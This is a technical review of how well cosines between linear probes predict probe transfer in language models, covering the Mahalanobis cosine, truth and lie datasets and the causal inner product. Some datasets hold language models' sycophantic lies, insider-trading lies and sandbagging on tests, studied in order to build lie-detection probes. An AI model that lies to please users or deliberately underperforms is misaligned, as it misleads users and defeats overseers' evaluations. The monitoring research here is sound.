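The limit s/√(4 + s²) is a textbook formula for the correlation between a score and a binary label when both labels are equally common. If the labels are coded as 0 and 1, their standard deviation is ½ and their covariance with the scores of w is ¼wᵀd. Dividing this covariance by ½ and by the standard deviation of the scores, √(wᵀPw(1 + s²/4)), gives s/√(4 + s²).

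The formula for finite z_max has a similar reading. It can be rewritten as

cos_S(w, r) = [s/√(4 + s²)] / [z_max/√(4 + z_max²)],

which is the source probe's correlation with the labels divided by the reference probe's. If the classes are well separated, the reference probe gives nearly the same score to every example in a class, so its scores are almost a copy of the labels and the denominator is close to 1.

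For well-separated classes, then, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to a direct measure of how well the source probe performs on labelled target data. It rises with the AUROC because both are increasing functions of s. The derivation also shows that this relation is nearly linear, with nearly the same line for every target dataset with a large z_max.

The cosine also cannot predict transfer from the source data alone, because the reference probe requires labelled target data. Anyone who has those labels can measure the source probe's transfer AUROC directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge the need for labels and suggest that an unsupervised method might find the reference direction instead. The Euclidean cosine needs a reference probe too, so the comparison between the two is fair.

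Labels are needed only to train the reference probe, because S is the covariance of all the target data, regardless of class. Researchers could therefore train the reference probe on a small labelled sample and estimate S from a much larger unlabelled one. But a small sample gives a worse reference probe, and the theorem applies only to the best probe.

### What the straight line assumes

The theorem makes assumptions about the target data and the reference probe but none about the source probe, which could come from any training method or even be a random direction.

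The formula for the cosine holds only if r is the Fisher discriminant of the target data, because the proof replaces wᵀPr with wᵀd. If the reference is a difference-of-means probe, this substitution is invalid and the cosine can rank probes in the wrong order. In the neuroimaging example with the changed covariance, the difference-of-means probe is (1, 0). Its Mahalanobis cosine is 0.95 with the old probe (1, 2), whose AUROC is 0.90, but only 0.90 with the best probe (1, −2), whose AUROC is 0.999. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte use logistic regression for the reference probe in their experiments, so the formula applies there only as far as that probe approximates the Fisher discriminant.

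The normality assumption matters only for the AUROC. It requires a probe's scores to be normally distributed within each class, which is much weaker than requiring this of the activations as a whole. A score is a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates, and these sums are often close to normal even if the individual coordinates are not. This argument is less convincing if a few very large coordinates dominate the sum, as they can in the residual stream.

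Outliers can change the correlation without changing the AUROC, because the correlation depends on the size of the scores and the AUROC depends only on their order. If five lies all score 1 and five honest answers all score 0, both the AUROC and the correlation with the labels are 1. Raising one lie's score to 100 leaves the AUROC at 1 but cuts the correlation to 0.35.

The factor of ¼ throughout the derivation comes from equally large classes. If a share p of the target examples is positive, p(1 − p) takes its place, and P becomes the average of the class covariances weighted by class size. For large z_max, the cosine is then

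s√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + p(1 − p)s²).

If only 1% of the examples are lies, the cosine of a probe with an SNR of 2 falls from 0.707 on balanced data to 0.195, but the probe's AUROC remains 0.921 if the two classes have equal variance along the probe. The central slope of the line rises from 0.564 to 2.8, so a cosine that indicates poor transfer on balanced data can indicate good transfer when lies are rare. Weighting the examples so that both classes count equally would restore the balanced formula, but it requires labels for all of the data.

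The last assumption, a large z_max, puts different datasets on the same line. A cosine of 1 means that the source probe is as good as the best linear probe, but on a hard task the best probe may be poor. With z_max = 1, a cosine of 1 gives an AUROC of only 0.76. The central slope is 1/√π divided by √(1 + 4/z_max²), which is 0.25 for z_max = 1, 0.40 for 2 and 0.47 for 3. At z_max = 20, the slope is within 0.5% of its limit, 1/√π. Hard datasets with different values of z_max therefore follow curves with different central slopes, although each curve may be nearly straight.

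Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report values of z_max above 20 for all their datasets, but they estimated z_max on the same examples from which they computed the means and covariances. With 8,192 coordinates and at most a few thousand examples, some direction gives all the examples in each class nearly the same score, whatever the labels are. This makes the estimate of z_max enormous even if the classes overlap, so the reported values don't show that the classes are that far apart. For normal scores, an SNR of 20 would mean an AUROC within about 10⁻⁴⁵ of 1, which no dataset could confirm.

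This overfitting does not disrupt the line and may even help produce it. The formula for the cosine is pure algebra, so it holds for sample means and covariances as well as the true ones. If the reference probe, a Fisher discriminant, overfits its training examples, it almost reproduces their labels. On those examples, its Mahalanobis cosine with a source probe is then almost exactly the correlation between the source probe's scores and the labels, even if the reference probe would do much worse on new data.

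## Tests of the Mahalanobis cosine on language models

Most of the evidence that the Mahalanobis cosine correlates with probe transfer in language models comes from two papers by overlapping teams. In February 2026, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues reported a nearly linear relation between the cosine and transfer AUROC, using one model and ten datasets. In June, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the test to three models and 24 datasets and added the theorem that explains the relation. A separate team found a weaker relation in November.

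### Ten datasets of truths and lies

Five of the ten datasets contain true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In one fictional pair, the first statement is that Peter Pan can fly and the second is that he cannot. The ethics dataset has 4,000 examples and the others about 1,200 each.

To collect sycophantic lies, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues first asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice science questions without context. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who prefers a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. They paired each lie with an honest response to the same question and biography, but with the user preferring the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just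 by detecting agreement.

The other four datasets cover lies under the inverted prompt, lies in role play, lies about insider trading, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The probes trained on the five truth types worked on one another's datasets and on some of the deception datasets, but not on sycophantic lies or the inverted prompt. A probe trained on all ten datasets did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset.

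Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues then plotted transfer AUROC against each cosine for every pair of source and target datasets. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variance in AUROC with the Mahalanobis cosine (R² = 0.98) and 56% with the Euclidean cosine (R² = 0.56). If the AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the line's predictions are typically off by about 0.03 with the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.13 with the Euclidean cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine also predicted the ranking of the pairs by AUROC better, with a squared rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.75.

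The Euclidean cosine was near zero for most pairs, whether or not the probe transferred. The definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while the sycophancy probe's AUROC on definitions was only 0.60.

Estimation noise may be one reason for such low values. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, trained pairs of probes for the same task on separate halves of the same data, with 54 to 150 examples in each half. Even with a covariance shrunk 30% of the way towards equal variances, the Euclidean cosine between the two halves' Fisher discriminants was only about 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the task. For difference-of-means probes it was 0.78 to 0.97. So a low Euclidean cosine between probes from two datasets need not mean that the model represents truth differently in them.

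### Failed transfer and shared directions

Two datasets can share a good probe direction even if neither dataset's own probe works on the other. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each class. The class means differ by (2, 4) in one dataset and by (2, −1) in the other. The best probe for the first dataset is (2, 4), and the two classes' mean scores on the second dataset differ by 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0. The probe's transfer AUROC is therefore 0.5, and its Euclidean and Mahalanobis cosines with the second dataset's best probe are both 0. But the probe (1, 0) has an SNR of 2 on both datasets, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

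Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the success of the probe trained on all ten datasets shows that a shared truth direction exists, although training on one dataset at a time does not find it. Failed transfer had led some earlier researchers to conclude instead that a model has several separate notions of truth.

To look for such directions, they trained a probe on all the datasets, erased its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The accuracy of the first direction ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also worked across all the datasets. After removing these directions and others shared by smaller groups of datasets, they trained probes on single datasets again. Those probes were still accurate on the dataset they were trained on but close to chance on the others. The model therefore has both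 general and specific directions, and a probe trained on one dataset can mix them.

A second experiment used LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to detect a chosen property. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues erased one truth type at a time and retrained the probes. Probes for the remaining types still worked on their own data, but each stopped transferring to some datasets while still transferring to others. In a simple model of shared subspaces fitted to these results, subspaces shared by three to six datasets had the most capacity.

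Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues also added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to see whether this changed its answers to 1,024 factual questions. They measured the probability of the correct answer divided by that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one dataset raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

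That conclusion is uncertain because the effects are small and the test questions are factual, which favours directions from factual datasets. The directions are also probe weights, and adding them to activations treats them as activation directions. Converting weights to activation directions requires an inner product, which here is implicitly the Euclidean one. The general direction's negative effect may come from this conversion, so it does not show that the model doesn't use what the probe detects.

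The same paper compares chat models with their base versions. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. In the Qwen models, however, the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so it depends partly on how the probe is fitted. The researchers also found that the probe directions were more similar in the base models. If that similarity is a Mahalanobis cosine, it provides little evidence beyond the AUROCs, because each nearly determines the other.

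### Three models and 24 datasets

The June paper added six datasets for classifying gender from text and eight standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment, identifying topics and answering questions. It also added three more layers of Llama-3.3-70B and two smaller models. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte split each target dataset in half. They computed the covariance and trained the reference probe on one half, then measured the source probe's AUROC on the other.

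The table gives the R² of the straight-line fit in each condition. The last column uses only the variance of each coordinate, with the covariances between coordinates set to zero.

| Model, layer and datasets | Mahalanobis | Euclidean | Variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 20, truth | 0.990 | 0.628 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 50, truth | 0.963 | 0.422 | 0.443 |
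| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 65, truth | 0.976 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, general tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 | 0.438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 | 0.717 |

The Mahalanobis cosine had an R² above 0.93 in every condition. The fitted slopes were close to the theoretical value of 0.564. Most were slightly below it, which the theory also predicts because the curve flattens at high AUROCs.

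The first row covers the same model, layer and kinds of data as the February test. The Mahalanobis fit is again 0.98, but the Euclidean fit dropped from 0.56 to 0.44. The February test used five-fold cross-validation, which trains each probe on more data than a half split does, so the drop may be another effect of noisy probe directions.

The contrast between the two cosines is largest on the general tasks. A sentiment probe and a topic probe have no obvious concept in common, yet the Mahalanobis cosine still tracks how well one performs on the other's task. This agrees with the theorem, which assumes nothing about where the source probe comes from.

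Correlations between coordinates are essential. Weighting by the variances alone did not consistently improve on the Euclidean cosine, and on the general tasks it explained almost none of the variation in AUROC. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe has the same effect on the cosine as this weighting, so it does not fix the Euclidean cosine. By contrast, shrinking the full covariance matrix with the Ledoit–Wolf method, a standard way to stabilise such estimates, changed R² by at most about 0.001.

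The November test, in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), used layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B. Five of its six datasets contain lies and honest answers that the model itself produced, and the sixth contains statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive. With logistic-regression probes, R² was 0.82 for the covariance-weighted cosine and 0.19 for the Euclidean cosine.

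Al Zami and colleagues preregistered a second test, which used no trained source probes. They had the model play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the mean activations. They did this for ten sets of role-play questions and used the ten resulting directions to score the five datasets of the model's own answers. The weighted cosine had an R² of 0.675 and the Euclidean cosine 0.405, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.37 for the difference.

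The covariance-weighted cosine does better in both tests, but neither result is close to 0.98. Al Zami and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, but their paper suggests two possible reasons. First, only about 6% of the examples in two of the six datasets are lies, and at that share the theoretical line is twice as steep as for balanced classes. Second, they refer to the "pooled covariance" of the test set. If this means the average covariance within each class, weighting the cosine by it would not give a straight line.

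### Where the straight line breaks down

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested violations of the theorem's conditions, some on real activations and some on simulated data.

| Change from the standard method | Data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.98 |
| Pooled covariance in place of total covariance | Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.83 |
| Difference-of-means reference probe | Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.79 |
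| Variances only | Llama-3.3-70B, general tasks | 0.002 |
| Small class separation, z_max from 0.1 to 2 | Simulated | 0.67 |
| Class imbalance, 50% to 0.4% positive | Simulated | 0.84 |

With the pooled covariance, the cosine is the SNR divided by z_max, the highest SNR that any linear probe could reach on the target data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte say the drop to 0.83 occurs because the curve of AUROC against SNR no longer cancels. Differences in z_max could also contribute to the drop. The estimates of z_max for the truth datasets at layer 33 range from 88 to 478. With a Fisher discriminant as the reference, a probe with an SNR of 2 would have an AUROC of 0.92 on both the dataset with the lowest estimate and the one with the highest, but its pooled cosine would be 0.023 on the first and 0.004 on the second.

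Many researchers use difference-of-means probes to find truth directions. They can still use one as the source probe, but the reference should be a Fisher discriminant or something close to it. Logistic regression was usually close enough. Replacing it with the Fisher discriminant raised R² from 0.936 to 0.982 on the general tasks and changed R² less elsewhere.

In the simulation with small class separation, the points for each value of z_max still fell close to a line, but the lines had different slopes, so a single line fitted all the points poorly. No real dataset tested this condition, because all of them were easy enough that probes scored above 0.95 on data like their training data. Properties that a model represents only weakly would be a better test. The real datasets in the June paper were also roughly balanced, whereas a lie detector in use would usually process far more honest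 answers than lies.

Departures from the normal distribution mattered much less. The scores within each class were mostly close to normal, and most of the heavy-tailed distributions came from sycophantic lies. In the February paper's simulations, which included heavy-tailed and skewed data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the Euclidean cosine.

### Does the cosine predict transfer?

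Both papers use "predicts" in the statistical sense, meaning that a line fits AUROCs the researchers have already measured. We can't use the cosine to estimate the AUROC before labelling any target data, because training the reference probe requires labels that we could use to measure the AUROC directly.

Besides requiring target labels, the Mahalanobis cosine depends directly on how well the source probe fits them. As derived earlier, it equals the source probe's correlation with the labels divided by the reference probe's. If the reference probe is nearly perfect, the cosine is itself a measure of the source probe's performance, so a close fit to AUROC is unsurprising. Al Zami and colleagues raised this problem and tested a simpler measure that needs no reference probe, the correlation between the source probe's scores and the labels. It predicted AUROC better, with an R² of 0.93 compared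 with 0.82 for the cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used one half of each dataset for the cosine and measured the AUROC on the other half, so the fit cannot come only from reusing the same examples. But because both halves come from the same dataset, the natural baseline is the source probe's AUROC on the half used for the cosine, which the paper does not report. For an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.04 with 185 examples (half of the smallest dataset) and about 0.01 with 2,000. Except on the smallest datasets, the AUROC on one half should therefore predict the AUROC on the other to within a few hundredths, about as accurately as the cosine does.

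Another reply is that the reference probe might not need labels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction using pairs of contradictory statements, without labels for which is true. The cosine would then be a genuine forecast, but they have not tested this. The method does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so we could not distinguish an AUROC of 0.8 from one of 0.2. The direction would also have to be close to the Fisher discriminant of the target data. If it were, we could use it as the lie detector instead of transferring a probe.

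The cosine might also help to explain why a transfer fails. A low Mahalanobis cosine is not much of an explanation by itself, since it is nearly the same fact as a low AUROC. But we can split its numerator into separate contributions. If v₁, v₂, … are the principal axes of the target data and λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along them, then

w₁ᵀSw₂ = λ₁(w₁ᵀv₁)(w₂ᵀv₁) + λ₂(w₁ᵀv₂)(w₂ᵀv₂) + …

A large negative term identifies an axis along which the two probes point in opposite directions and the data vary a lot. Researchers could then look for the feature that changes along that axis, which the AUROC alone would not reveal. Neither paper reports this analysis.

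The result is most clearly useful as a warning against relying on Euclidean cosines to predict transfer. Azizian and colleagues had earlier reported that truth directions were nearly orthogonal across tasks and that Euclidean cosine had a correlation of only 0.59 with transfer AUROC. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that the correlation is low because of the choice of cosine. Their data support this, since probe pairs with Euclidean cosines near zero ranged from almost perfect transfer to almost none.

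### How far apart are the classes?

The estimates of z_max in the June paper range from 22 to 2,725. Overfitting inflates them, and the sample sizes and method of calculation suggest that they are far too high, though this inference does not appear in the paper.

The activations have between 3,584 and 8,192 coordinates, depending on the model. The halves used for the estimates contain between about 185 and about 2,000 examples. With 1,000 examples and 8,192 coordinates, the sample variance within the classes is zero along at least 7,194 dimensions. The difference between the class means almost always has a component in those dimensions, even if the labels are random, and the sample SNR along that component is infinite.

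The calculation gives a finite answer only if one adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte added 10⁻⁶ for their Fisher discriminants. Suppose they did the same for z_max, and let ℓ be the length of the component along which the sample has no within-class variance. This component adds ℓ²/10⁻⁶ to z_max², so z_max is at least 1,000ℓ. With a constant of 10⁻⁴, the bound would be 100ℓ, so where this component dominates, the choice of constant could change the estimate tenfold on the same data.

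Overfitting remains a problem even with more examples than coordinates. For n normally distributed examples with d coordinates and random labels split evenly between two classes, the average squared estimate of z_max is

(n − 2)/(n − d − 3) · 4d/n.

Because the labels are random, the true value is 0. With 768 coordinates, 5,000 examples give an estimate of about 0.85, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.73, and 1,000 examples give about 3.7, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.995. In a related example from *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), whitening 5,000 normally distributed points in 768 dimensions with their own sample covariance reduced the standard deviation of their distances from the centre from 0.707 to 0.649.

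Performance on new examples gives a safer lower limit on z_max, because no probe's true SNR can exceed it. An AUROC of 0.95 implies an SNR of 2.3, and an AUROC of 0.999 implies 4.4. The true z_max could be higher, because a trained probe is rarely the best possible one, but these results provide no evidence for values in the hundreds. If z_max were 2.3 on one dataset and 4.4 on another, the central slopes would be 0.43 and 0.51, whereas the paper's estimates imply slopes within 0.5% of each other.

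The close empirical fit is inconclusive because an overfitted reference probe can produce a common line even if the classes overlap. Repeating the estimates with shuffled labels would show how much of z_max comes from overfitting. If the estimates stayed in the hundreds, the original values would be almost no evidence of the true distance between the classes.

### Comparisons with the causal and Fisher inner products

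No published study appears to have compared the causal inner product or the Fisher information metric with the Euclidean and Mahalanobis cosines on the same probe transfers between language-model datasets. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte discuss the causal inner product as related work but do not test it.

The nearest comparison is in *How to track your tangent space* (2026), which applies Euclidean, Mahalanobis and Fisher metrics to the same activations. It uses them to project onto tangent spaces, which are flat approximations to the curved surface near which activations lie. The Fisher metric gave much the same results as the Euclidean one, whether it was computed for each context or averaged over 3,200 contexts per layer. The paper does not compare probes, and its Mahalanobis metric uses the inverse covariance, which suits activation directions. *FishBack* (2026) uses the Fisher metric to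 convert a probe direction into a steering direction that should leave unrelated predictions unchanged, which is also a different problem from probe transfer.

A direct comparison would need little new work, because researchers could keep the same probes and AUROCs and change only the matrix in the cosine. A foreseeable limitation is that an inner product fixed for the whole model, like the Euclidean one, gives the same cosine for transfer from dataset A to dataset B as from B to A, even when the two AUROCs differ.

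## The causal inner product

The causal inner product takes its matrix from a language model's vocabulary, so it requires no target data. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* to give orthogonal directions to concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it describes. It is a candidate for comparing probes because it weights directions by how the model uses them, although they didn't design it to predict probe transfer.

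### Concepts as pairs of words

A token's output score is hᵀu, where h is the final activation and u is the token's unembedding vector. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are the difference between their scores, hᵀ(u_queen − u_king). The vector u_queen − u_king is therefore a probe direction for which of the two words is more likely to come next.

Park and colleagues define a binary concept by pairs of words that differ in only one respect. The pairs for male/female include (king, queen) and (man, woman). If the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors points the same way for every pair, that direction w represents the concept.

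Two concepts are causally separable if each can take any value, whatever the value of the other. English/French and male/female are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English/French and English/Russian are not separable, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

A concept should also have an activation direction d, which we can add to h to change that concept without changing the concepts separable from it. Adding d₁, the activation direction of concept 1, changes the log-odds along a probe direction w by d₁ᵀw. So d₁ must satisfy d₁ᵀw₁ > 0, and d₁ᵀw₂ = 0 for every concept 2 that is separable from concept 1.

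Park and colleagues argue that the training objective doesn't single out an inner product, because it depends on the vectors only through the output probabilities. They therefore require that w₁ᵀMw₂ = 0 for every separable pair. Such an M also converts probe directions into activation directions, because Mw₁ satisfies both conditions on d₁. If the separable concepts span the space, only positive multiples of Mw₁ satisfy both.

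### Deriving the matrix from the vocabulary

Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, for separable concepts, d₁ᵀu and d₂ᵀu are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. For example, if we draw a token uniformly at random, knowing whether it is French should barely help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. If C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, the assumption means d₁ᵀCd₂ = 0 or, since d = Mw up to scale, w₁ᵀMCMw₂ = 0.

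Now let k be the number of coordinates, and take k concepts that are all separable from one another and whose directions span the space. Scale each direction so that wᵀMw = 1, and make these directions the columns of a matrix G. The two conditions become

GᵀMG = I

GᵀMCMG = E,

where E is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The first gives M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹ and GᵀM = G⁻¹. Substituting this into the second gives C = GEGᵀ. If E is the identity, then C = GGᵀ, and so

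M = C⁻¹.

The k diagonal entries of E are free. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them and set them all to 1. The k concepts stay orthogonal whatever the choice, but other cosines can change. If two separable concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), every diagonal M keeps them orthogonal, but the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) can take any value between −1 and 1. Probes for truth or deception may not be among the k concepts, so their cosine could depend on this arbitrary choice.

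The formula M = C⁻¹ therefore rests on five assumptions:

- A single output token reveals the value of a concept.
- All the word pairs for a concept differ along one direction.
- A causal inner product exists, and k mutually separable concepts span the space.
- Separable concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary when every token counts equally.
- The k free entries all equal 1.

In an example vocabulary of four tokens, the unembedding vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), so their Euclidean cosine is 0.71. The coordinates have variances of 0.5 and 0.25 and a covariance of 0.25, and weighting by the inverse of this covariance matrix gives a cosine of 0. The activation direction for gender, C⁻¹w, is a multiple of (1, −1). Adding it to an activation raises the logit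 of "queen" relative to "king" and of "reine" relative to "roi", but doesn't change the logit of "roi" relative to "king". Adding the probe direction (1, 0) would also raise "roi" relative to "king".

Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on which words are tokens. If we remove "reine" from the example, gender and language become correlated over the remaining three words, and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. Real vocabularies have such gaps. LLaMA-2, for instance, splits "princess" into two tokens. A single gap hardly matters among 32,000 tokens, but LLaMA-2's training data were 90% English, so it probably lacks many more French words than English ones. Weighting tokens by frequency wouldn't solve the problem, because separable concepts can be correlated in ordinary text. Park and colleagues chose a uniform draw for this reason.

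The first assumption excludes many concepts that matter for probes. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that truthfulness has no word pairs, since no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Word pairs can also be ambiguous, because "king" and "queen" are neighbouring playing cards too. We can still apply C⁻¹ to a truth probe trained in the usual way, but we can't use word pairs to check whether C⁻¹ treats truthfulness correctly.

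### The forms for probe and activation directions

Unembedding vectors transform like probe directions, so their covariance takes the opposite place from the covariance of the activations.

| Covariance | Weight for probe directions | Weight for activation directions |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (S) | S | S⁻¹ |
| Unembedding vectors (C) | C⁻¹ | C |

Nguyen and Leng give both forms for C, whitening unembedding directions with C^(−1/2) and activation directions with C^(1/2). Their squared length for an activation direction d is dᵀCd. Adding d to the final activation changes each token's score by dᵀu, and dᵀCd is the variance of these changes over the vocabulary. A displacement that raises every score equally has zero length, which is appropriate because it leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

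Weighting activation directions by C⁻¹ instead of C can be worse than not weighting them at all. In the four-word example, the activation directions for gender and language are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Their cosine is 0 when weighted by C, −0.71 without weighting, and −0.95 when weighted by C⁻¹, so weighting by C⁻¹ would make two separable concepts look nearly opposite.

Both forms apply to the final layer, where the model multiplies activations by the unembedding vectors. Truth probes usually use activations from earlier layers, which pass through many layers before they affect the output. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work.

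### Evidence on orthogonality

Park and colleagues tested their inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Of these, 22 came from a standard set of word analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one was the contrast between common and uncommon words. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the unembedding vectors of 4 to 63 word pairs. For every concept except thing/part (e.g. bus and seats), the word pairs lined up with a direction estimated from the concept's other pairs much better than random word pairs did.

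Under the causal inner product, most concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were groups of related concepts, such as verb forms and language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French/Spanish. Park and colleagues attribute this overlap to spelling rules, since German capitalises all nouns.

The Euclidean inner product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, although the contrast between common and uncommon words had high cosines with many of them. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product failed to capture the relations between concepts, while the causal one still worked. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests why the Euclidean version can work. Training tends to give a concept's activation direction a large dot product with its own unembedding direction and a small one with the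 unembedding directions of other concepts. If a concept's two directions also align, different concepts end up nearly orthogonal.

Park and colleagues also converted the concept directions to activation directions and checked that separable concepts were then uncorrelated over the vocabulary. This adds no evidence, because the covariance they checked is (C⁻¹w₁)ᵀC(C⁻¹w₂) = w₁ᵀC⁻¹w₂, which is the inner product they had already measured.

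Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. Most of their experiments repeat those in a follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". Golechha and colleagues found the same orthogonality with random categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine") and with unembedding vectors from an untrained model. Words for joy also appeared unrelated to sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine.

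A heatmap full of values near zero is weak evidence for the causal inner product, partly because whitening can make all the unembedding vectors exactly orthogonal if there are at least as many coordinates as tokens. Real models have more tokens than coordinates, so whitening can't do this, but the cosines between random directions in LLaMA-2-7B still have a standard deviation of only about 0.016.

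The pairs that are not orthogonal could be more informative, but some of their overlap comes from shared words. If a, b and c are unrelated vectors of equal length, b − a and c − a have a cosine of ½. The concepts "accept/accepts" and "accept/accepted" share the word "accept" in the same way, so a block of overlapping verb concepts would appear even in an untrained model. The overlap between capitalisation and languages is harder to explain by shared words.

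Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) focus on these deviations in *When Language Representations Interact*. They computed causal inner products between concept directions for all 28 pairs of eight European languages, plus three other concepts, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. C⁻¹ was the correct weight because they compared differences of unembedding vectors. When two language pairs had no language in common, their directions were usually nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions followed linguistic similarity. They concede that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality, but argue that the pattern of exceptions can't be noise. Shared spelling may contribute to that pattern, though. "Casa" means "house" in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and if it is one token, all three languages use the same unembedding vector.

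Yao and colleagues partly defend the causal inner product. They accept that near-orthogonality isn't specific to learned concepts, but argue that specifying the inner product turns a vague disagreement into a testable question. For example, researchers could replace the eigenvectors of C with random ones, keep the eigenvalues, and check whether separable concepts become less orthogonal.

### Moving concepts between languages

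Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, ran this kind of control on a different task. They wanted to predict a concept's direction in one language from its direction in another. The simplest method, called Procrustes alignment, fits a rotation Q between the two languages. Their version whitens the source direction first and reverses the whitening for the target:

v_target = C_target^(1/2) Qᵀ C_source^(−1/2) v_source.

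The test covered 17 models on four language pairs, for 68 combinations. The whitened method beat plain Procrustes alignment in 50.3% of comparisons, and a version with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat it in 51.0%. The difference between the real and random versions was far from significant (p = 0.95), and neither was noticeably better than plain alignment.

Whether the null result counts against the causal inner product depends on which vectors Acharya and colleagues moved. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) is correct for differences of unembedding vectors, but activation directions should be multiplied by C_source^(1/2) and then by C_target^(−1/2). The paper writes the causal inner product as uᵀC⁻¹v without separating the two kinds of direction. Its main method for finding concepts takes differences between mean final-layer activations, although an appendix describes the concept vectors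 as coming from the unembedding matrix. If they moved activation directions, they applied the inverse where the theory requires the covariance itself, so the null result doesn't test the theory's prediction. If they moved unembedding differences, the result counts against using C for transport.

They also added 0.1 to the diagonal of C. If the variances of the unembedding vectors were much smaller than 0.1, the matrix would be close to a multiple of the identity, and whitening would have almost no effect with real or random eigenvectors. The paper reports ratios of largest to smallest eigenvalue in the thousands or higher, which would rule this out if the ratios were computed after adding the 0.1.

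Because the transport failed, Acharya and colleagues examined where concepts lie relative to C. They found that activation directions for concepts lie mostly where the unembedding vectors vary little. Their measure is zero if a direction's squared length is spread over the eigenvectors in proportion to variance, and negative if more of it lies in the low-variance ones. It averaged −0.28 and was negative in all 17 models. However, random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28, because they spread their length equally over all eigenvectors. Concept directions scored lower than random ones in 13 of the 17 models. Concept directions computed from differences of unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern, averaging 0.05 to 0.10 in four models, compared with about −0.1 for random word pairs.

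The causal inner product would predict roughly this contrast. If d = C⁻¹w, then d is w with its component along each eigenvector of C divided by the variance in that direction. For example, if w has equal components along two eigenvectors with variances of 4 and 1, the high-variance direction accounts for half of w's squared length but only 6% of d's. So the paper's positive finding gives the theory some support, even though its transport test found no benefit. The support is weak because the paper's activation directions represent words the model has just processed, whereas the theory concerns the word it will produce next.

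### Evidence on probe transfer

None of these studies compared the causal cosine with transfer AUROC. Park and colleagues showed that the French/Spanish direction computed from word pairs separates final activations for French and Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male/female direction doesn't. This is a kind of transfer from isolated words to running text. But the direction is a plain average of unembedding differences, and the causal inner product only sets its length, so any other inner product would give the same result.

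Marinov and colleagues found a case where a probe transfers between concepts they count as separable. Their Italian/Portuguese direction partly distinguished French text from Spanish text, although the two pairs share no language. They attribute this to linguistic similarity.

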